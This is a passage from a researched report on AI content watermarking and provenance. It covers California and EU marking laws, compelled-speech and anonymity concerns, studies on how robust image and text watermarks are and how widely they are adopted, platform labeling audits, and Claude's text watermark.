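FIRE also argues that a law burdening speech must fit a particular problem, and that blanket marking does not. It expects that bad actors will use tools from other states or countries and that the marks will make honest users look deceptive. EFF did not make this constitutional argument, but its technical argument could matter in court, because it is harder for a state to justify requiring everyone to use a mark that deceivers can easily avoid.

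In July 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed neither EFF nor the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which often brings free speech cases, among the supporters or opponents of AB 853. The listed opponents were three technology trade associations and California Civil Liberties Advocacy, a group separate from the ACLU. One of the trade associations objected that the state was legislating before compliance tools were widely available.

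### Why the AB 2839 ruling does not settle the matter

A court applied the compelled-speech argument to visible labels in August 2025, when it struck down AB 2839, a California law on deceptive election content. The law banned distributing altered audio and video that seemed authentic and was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's chances or undermine confidence in an election. It exempted satire only if the satirist added a prominent disclaimer. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, was one of the plaintiffs.

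The court applied strict scrutiny, its most demanding test, because the law regulated speech according to its content. To pass, a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, reports that the court accepted the state's interest in protecting elections but found the law far too broad because it did not require actual harm and let anyone who received the material sue. The state had less restrictive options, such as educating voters or answering false claims with true ones.

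The court ruled against the law despite its exemption for satire. It wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke," and on a phone the required text could fill the screen. Someone who turned the flooded subway picture into a parody of a mayor's campaign would have had to tell viewers up front that it was fake.

Unlike this disclaimer, the hidden mark that California requires is added by the AI provider, so users don't have to say anything themselves. Viewers see the joke as its author intended unless they choose to check the file. The requirement also applies to pictures that have nothing to do with candidates, which gives a court less reason to treat it as a rule about particular content. A judge might therefore apply a less demanding test than in the AB 2839 case. But *X Corp.* shows that companies can win compelled-speech cases too, and FIRE does not accept that a statement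 stops being compelled because it is hidden.

The ruling did not end all visible labels. Another California law of 2024, AB 2355, requires clear disclosures on AI-altered campaign materials, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not list it among the election laws that courts had blocked by June 2026. SB 942 required companies to offer a visible label but never forced users to display one. Becker defended dropping even that requirement on the practical ground that visible labels lead people to assume unlabeled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which had sponsored AB 853, objected that a visible label was still the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from.

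Hidden marks may be easier to defend against a compelled-speech claim, but they are worse for anonymity. Someone who does not know that a file contains a record cannot decide against publishing it for that reason, as a satirist could after seeing a disclaimer. The printer dots had the same problem.

### A filmmaker's name in a leaked clip

WITNESS, a human rights group that works with people who film abuses, has described how signed provenance could expose someone who did not use AI. Masnick (2026) retells the scenario in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. A documentary filmmaker records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give it to investigative reporters anonymously. Her production software follows the C2PA standard, which her international distributors require. When she installed the program, she entered the name, email address and country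 it requested.

Suppose the program copies her name into the signed record of every file it exports. The clip she sends then contains her name, although it doesn't appear on screen. If the reporters publish or forward the original file, the company she filmed can read the record with any compatible program. The signature makes matters worse by showing that the record is intact. She could protect herself by recording the screen or removing the metadata, but only if she knows about the record. Removing it would also deprive the reporters of evidence that the footage is genuine.

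C2PA's defenders can reply that the standard does not require people to identify themselves and lets them sign anonymously or under a pseudonym. This is a good answer to the claim that signed provenance is inherently a system for identifying people. It helps the filmmaker less, because she filled in a routine form without knowing where her answers would go. Her safety depends on what the software does by default and how clearly it warns her.

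A record that leaves out the name may still identify the person who filmed. If a clip shows a factory floor and its record gives the phone model and the exact time, the factory's managers can compare it with the shift schedule. Perhaps five employees were in the room and only one owns that phone. From 2028, new cameras and phones for sale in California will record the device and the time by default.

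SB 1000 includes the kind of warning the filmmaker needed. A checking tool may reveal someone's personal information only if that person agreed to include it after being told that they can't retract it from copies already in circulation. But the rule applies only to the tools that AI providers must supply, so another program may still display a name that remains in the file.

WITNESS objects to marking done badly, but does not conclude that lawmakers should abandon marking. Masnick notes that it generally supports AI transparency rules and was apparently involved in drafting the EU's code of practice. Consumer Reports, which tests products and lobbies for consumers, supported AB 853 because scammers use cloned voices and faces, and research suggests that people overestimate their ability to spot deepfakes. It wanted cameras to offer marks for authentic footage and platforms to display them.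 Such marks can serve these purposes without naming the person who shot the footage.

Anonymity is harder to reconcile with robustness. EFF considered the easy removal of marks a weakness, but it protects the filmmaker. California requires hidden marks on AI content to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove," and if she uses AI to alter the footage, her clip will need one too. The version of AB 853 before the Senate in July 2025 would also have banned software designed mainly to remove the marks it required, including those added by cameras. Mayer Brown's summary of the signed law does not list that ban.

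## What research and the rules of 2025 and 2026 show about EFF's argument

In January 2024 EFF doubted that anyone could build a mark as durable as California now requires. Since then researchers have attacked dozens of watermarks, and companies have come to use marks far more widely, so most of EFF's predictions can be checked against evidence.

### Removing image watermarks

Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, tested 32 image watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration, from ordinary compression to programs designed to erase marks. They allowed each detector to falsely flag one unmarked image in 10,000 and measured how often it still recognized marked images after they were altered. No watermark withstood every kind of alteration.

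Many recent watermarks survived compression, blurring and small crops. Rotating the picture by an unusual angle defeated many of them, because the pattern no longer lined up with the one the detector checks for. Regeneration, in which a second AI model redraws the picture, damaged the watermarks most. The redrawn picture may differ noticeably from the original, but it contains little of the old pattern.

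Marks that a generator builds in as it creates the picture, like the tree-ring design that Srinivasan described in 2024, survived redrawing much better than marks added to a finished picture. Google adds SynthID to finished pictures, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). Abud and colleagues do not single out SynthID, so their results suggest but do not demonstrate that it shares this weakness.

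Gowal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, separate robustness to everyday changes from security against malicious ones, much as EFF separated advisory from adversarial marks. They report that a version of SynthID offered to partners withstood everyday changes better than rival systems did. But they write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

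Specialists can still remove a robust watermark. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes an entry in a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. The team removed the StegaStamp marks from all 150 test images and scored 0.13 for lost quality, which it considered minimal, but it placed only fifth of 65. Abud and colleagues found StegaStamp to be the most robust of the watermarks added after generation, though its robustness comes with more visible changes to the picture.

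The best result for the defenders comes from *SERUM* (2026), which introduces a new mark for image generators. Its detector recognized more than 99% of marked images after each of four removal methods, 91% and 88.5% after two harsher ones, and 58% after the harshest. Some older marks survived the mild methods, but their detection rates fell sharply after the harsh ones. However, these tests allowed false alarms on 1% of unmarked images, 100 times the rate in the *WARP* tests. A social network that checked 10 million genuine photographs at that rate would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them.

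People who make casual fakes may not remove the hidden watermark. In five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, Google's Gemini chatbot recognized images from Google's own generator after testers had removed watermarks, apparently the visible ones.

The evidence supports EFF's prediction that determined people can remove watermarks. But it casts doubt on the idea that a simple edit is enough, which readers could take from EFF's one-bit example.

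### How much AI content has a mark

For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig made at least two images with each of 50 widely used generators. They inspected the files, read each company's documentation and ran the detectors they could obtain. Only 19 of the 50 generators (38%) added a machine-readable mark, and most of those used metadata. Nine added a visible label, but five of those let users turn it off, in some cases by paying.

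Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 services, most of which used someone else's model. Several of those 40 used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which supply watermarking software, but their images often lacked the mark.

These figures count services, not images. A few large companies probably produce a big share of all AI images, and those companies are the most likely to add marks. The survey also predates the EU's marking rules and would have missed any undisclosed watermark that had no public detector. It therefore shows that people who wanted to deceive could choose from many services that didn't mark their images, but not that most AI images are unmarked today.

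A mark also does little for viewers if the platform ignores it. In October 2025, the publication Indicator found that five platforms had labeled only 169 of its 516 AI posts. In a second audit in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test with more AI tools, run on September 21, 2026. The researchers made 17 realistic images and videos with ten tools, and free checking programs could read marks in 15 of them. A day after the uploads, the platforms had labeled 36 of 59 posts (61%). A dash in the table means the researchers did not test that platform.

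| Platform | Labeled in March 2026 | Labeled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 posts |
| LinkedIn | 67% | — |
| Pinterest | 67% | — |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 posts |
| X | — | 7 of 17 posts |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 posts |

The two tests used different files, so Instagram's sharp improvement may partly reflect the choice of tools. TikTok's and YouTube's failure to label OpenAI's files in September is hard to excuse, because those files had ordinary metadata, signed provenance and a SynthID watermark.

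Nobody had tried to hide anything in these tests. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 real posts in August 2026 and examined a random 500 by eye. Among the posts they had found with search terms such as "flood," "war" and "trump," they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 had a platform label. Where the platform showed a view count, deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers could not determine how many of the unlabeled deepfakes had lost a mark and how many had never had one.

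Platforms can also try to detect AI content without relying on marks. YouTube introduced such a system in May 2026, and the share of new videos labeled as AI then rose sharply. Because the system can be wrong, YouTube lets creators remove the labels it adds. Earlier, *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) had found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform mislabeled human work.

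The evidence supports EFF's claim that a missing mark proves nothing about a picture. EFF also expects that most images would remain unmarked, which is plausible but untested, since these studies don't estimate the marked share of all images online.

### Signed photographs

EFF preferred signed camera photographs to AI watermarks, although it expected that most cameras would never sign their pictures. Manufacturers have moved faster than that prediction suggested. Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Dream machine* (2026) reports that most major camera makers and editing platforms supported the C2PA standard by late 2025. It also notes that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, favors "fingerprinting real media" over trying to identify AI fakes, which is close to EFF's position.

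Even with support from most manufacturers, most cameras in use may not sign, because a company can add the feature to just one expensive model and people keep old cameras for years. California's requirement for new cameras and phones begins only in 2028. Adoption figures also don't measure how well manufacturers protect their private keys, and anyone who obtained a key could sign a fake.

EFF thought signing would work better because nobody has an incentive to remove the record, but platforms remove it even without one. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts again, most of the metadata and signed records were gone, but the marks that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers look for were still readable. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a signed record of its own label.

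In ordinary handling, the hidden watermark outlasted the signed record that EFF preferred. The test used AI files, but camera records follow the same standard, so platforms would probably discard them too. A newspaper that receives the original file from a photographer can still check the signature, but someone who sees the picture on social media usually can't. EFF's prediction has held up reasonably well for professional use but poorly for the public.

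### Article 50 and the duty to mark text

In January 2024 Hoffman-Andrews pointed out that AI companies were not marking text at all. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026, now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The European Commission says the method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible."

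Organizations that publish AI content must separately disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A provider or publisher that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Systems already on the market in August had a grace period until December 2.

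The law leaves two gaps that matter for EFF's argument. People acting in a purely personal capacity do not have to disclose deepfakes, so the person behind the joke picture of a flooded subway is probably exempt. And according to Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), the marking duty applies to finished systems such as apps and websites, not to the models inside them. On that reading, a developer can publish an open model without a watermark, and someone who downloads it can produce unmarked text at home.

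A code of practice written by independent experts explains how companies can comply. The Commission published the final version on June 10, 2026 (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code's measures as evidence of compliance, while other companies have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission reports that 266 organizations had signed by November 18. They include at least five of the seven companies that first made the White House pledge.

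### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic adopted Google's text watermark because of the European rules, but it marks Claude's text worldwide. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka asked why users outside Europe should be affected, since the technique needs no retraining and Anthropic could switch it on for Europeans alone. A reader replied that the law may also cover text produced elsewhere but used in the EU.

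Unlike the word-list method in EFF's argument, Google's SynthID-Text does not favor a fixed set of words. Suppose Claude is describing a cold day and could equally well write "overcast" or "grey." Normally a random number settles the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words settle it. Claude may write "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next, so readers see no pattern. A detector with the key can work out which choices the key would have produced and check how often the text matches them.

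The method works only where the model can choose among several suitable words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia," only "Mathematica" fits, so the key cannot affect the choice. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker mark, and short texts may not contain enough choices for a reliable result. For six older models, Anthropic warns that changing the settings that control how randomly the model picks words can also make the mark unreliable. Someone who can change those settings may be able to get unmarked text without rewriting anything.

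Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Raschka thinks moderate to severe rephrasing by another AI that doesn't mark its output would remove the watermark, though the text might suffer because the editor doesn't know which words carry it and has to change many. Hoffman-Andrews described this method in 2024. Neither Anthropic nor Raschka says what share of the words someone would have to change.

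EFF had also objected to both public and secret detectors, and Anthropic's falls between the two. By December 2026, regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations, EU civil society groups and selected businesses with their own legal duties could apply to use it. The restriction makes it harder to remove a watermark by trial and error, but an ordinary reader still can't check a suspicious post.

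#### Proofreading and quality

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread it. People who use Claude for proofreading have been the angriest critics, according to *Claude's hidden AI watermark* by the software vendor Revolgy. Anthropic replies that the mark applies only to words Claude chooses, and Claude chooses very few when it proofreads.

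A rough calculation supports Anthropic's position, at least for light corrections. On the simplified word-count score from EFF's argument, an 800-word essay with 40 words chosen by Claude would score about 0.6, well within the range expected by chance. Claude would have to choose about 280 of the words to raise the score to 4. Anthropic's real detector works differently, so these figures are only a rough guide.

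Translation is a more serious problem, because Claude chooses every word. If a student wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it into English, the translation would carry the mark throughout. Anthropic acknowledges that its detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A teacher would therefore be wrong to treat a positive result as proof of cheating.

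Other critics object to the watermark's effect on the writing, an effect that the blog Daring Fireball called "adulteration." The main reply is Google DeepMind's tests, which Anthropic cites. Google used the watermark on a portion of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports the same result from its internal tests.

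All of this evidence comes from companies that use the technique, and ratings of chatbot answers might miss a subtle loss of quality that would bother a novelist. Still, there is little reason to expect harm, because the key only affects the choice among words that Claude might have used anyway. The critics would need to show that readers can tell the difference.

#### What lawmakers ask for

Laws can require more than any text watermark can deliver. Fábrega and colleagues examined 49 US and EU policy documents dating from 2022 to the start of 2025. Fourteen bills and laws required AI providers to mark their output, all in terms so broad that literal compliance might be impossible. For example, a request for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick* has only one right answer, so the wording can't be varied to form a watermark, and a one-letter reply is too short to hide a date and time. Article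 50 is just as broad, but its reference to technical feasibility gives companies some leeway.

Seven of the bills also banned removing marks. Fábrega and colleagues warn that such a ban could criminalize people who compress an image or tidy the spaces in a document, as well as researchers who test how easily marks come off. They consider existing watermarks fairly easy to remove, as EFF did.

EFF's prediction that text would be the hardest case has therefore held up. But a major chatbot now marks its text by default, so people who copy and paste it without thinking will often leave evidence that it was AI-generated.

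### Effects on disinformation

None of these studies measures whether watermarks reduce disinformation. Abud and colleagues counted surviving marks, and both teams led by Rijsbosch counted marks or labels. Even if a platform labeled every AI picture correctly, people could still believe and share the false ones.

The closest evidence comes from research on visible labels, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarize in their 2026 paper. Several studies found that labels help people recognize AI content and can help counter misinformation. Others found that labels do not eliminate the harm, can make people doubt true claims presented with AI images, and can make unlabeled fakes more believable. Klyman and DiResta warned of this last effect in 2024. Some studies found that labeled posts get less engagement, which gives people who post for likes a reason to avoid the label.

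These findings make EFF's central claim plausible, but it is untested. The opposing hope that a little friction will noticeably reduce the number of casual fakes is also untested. A direct test would compare how far false pictures spread, and how many people believe them, before and after a platform starts reading marks.
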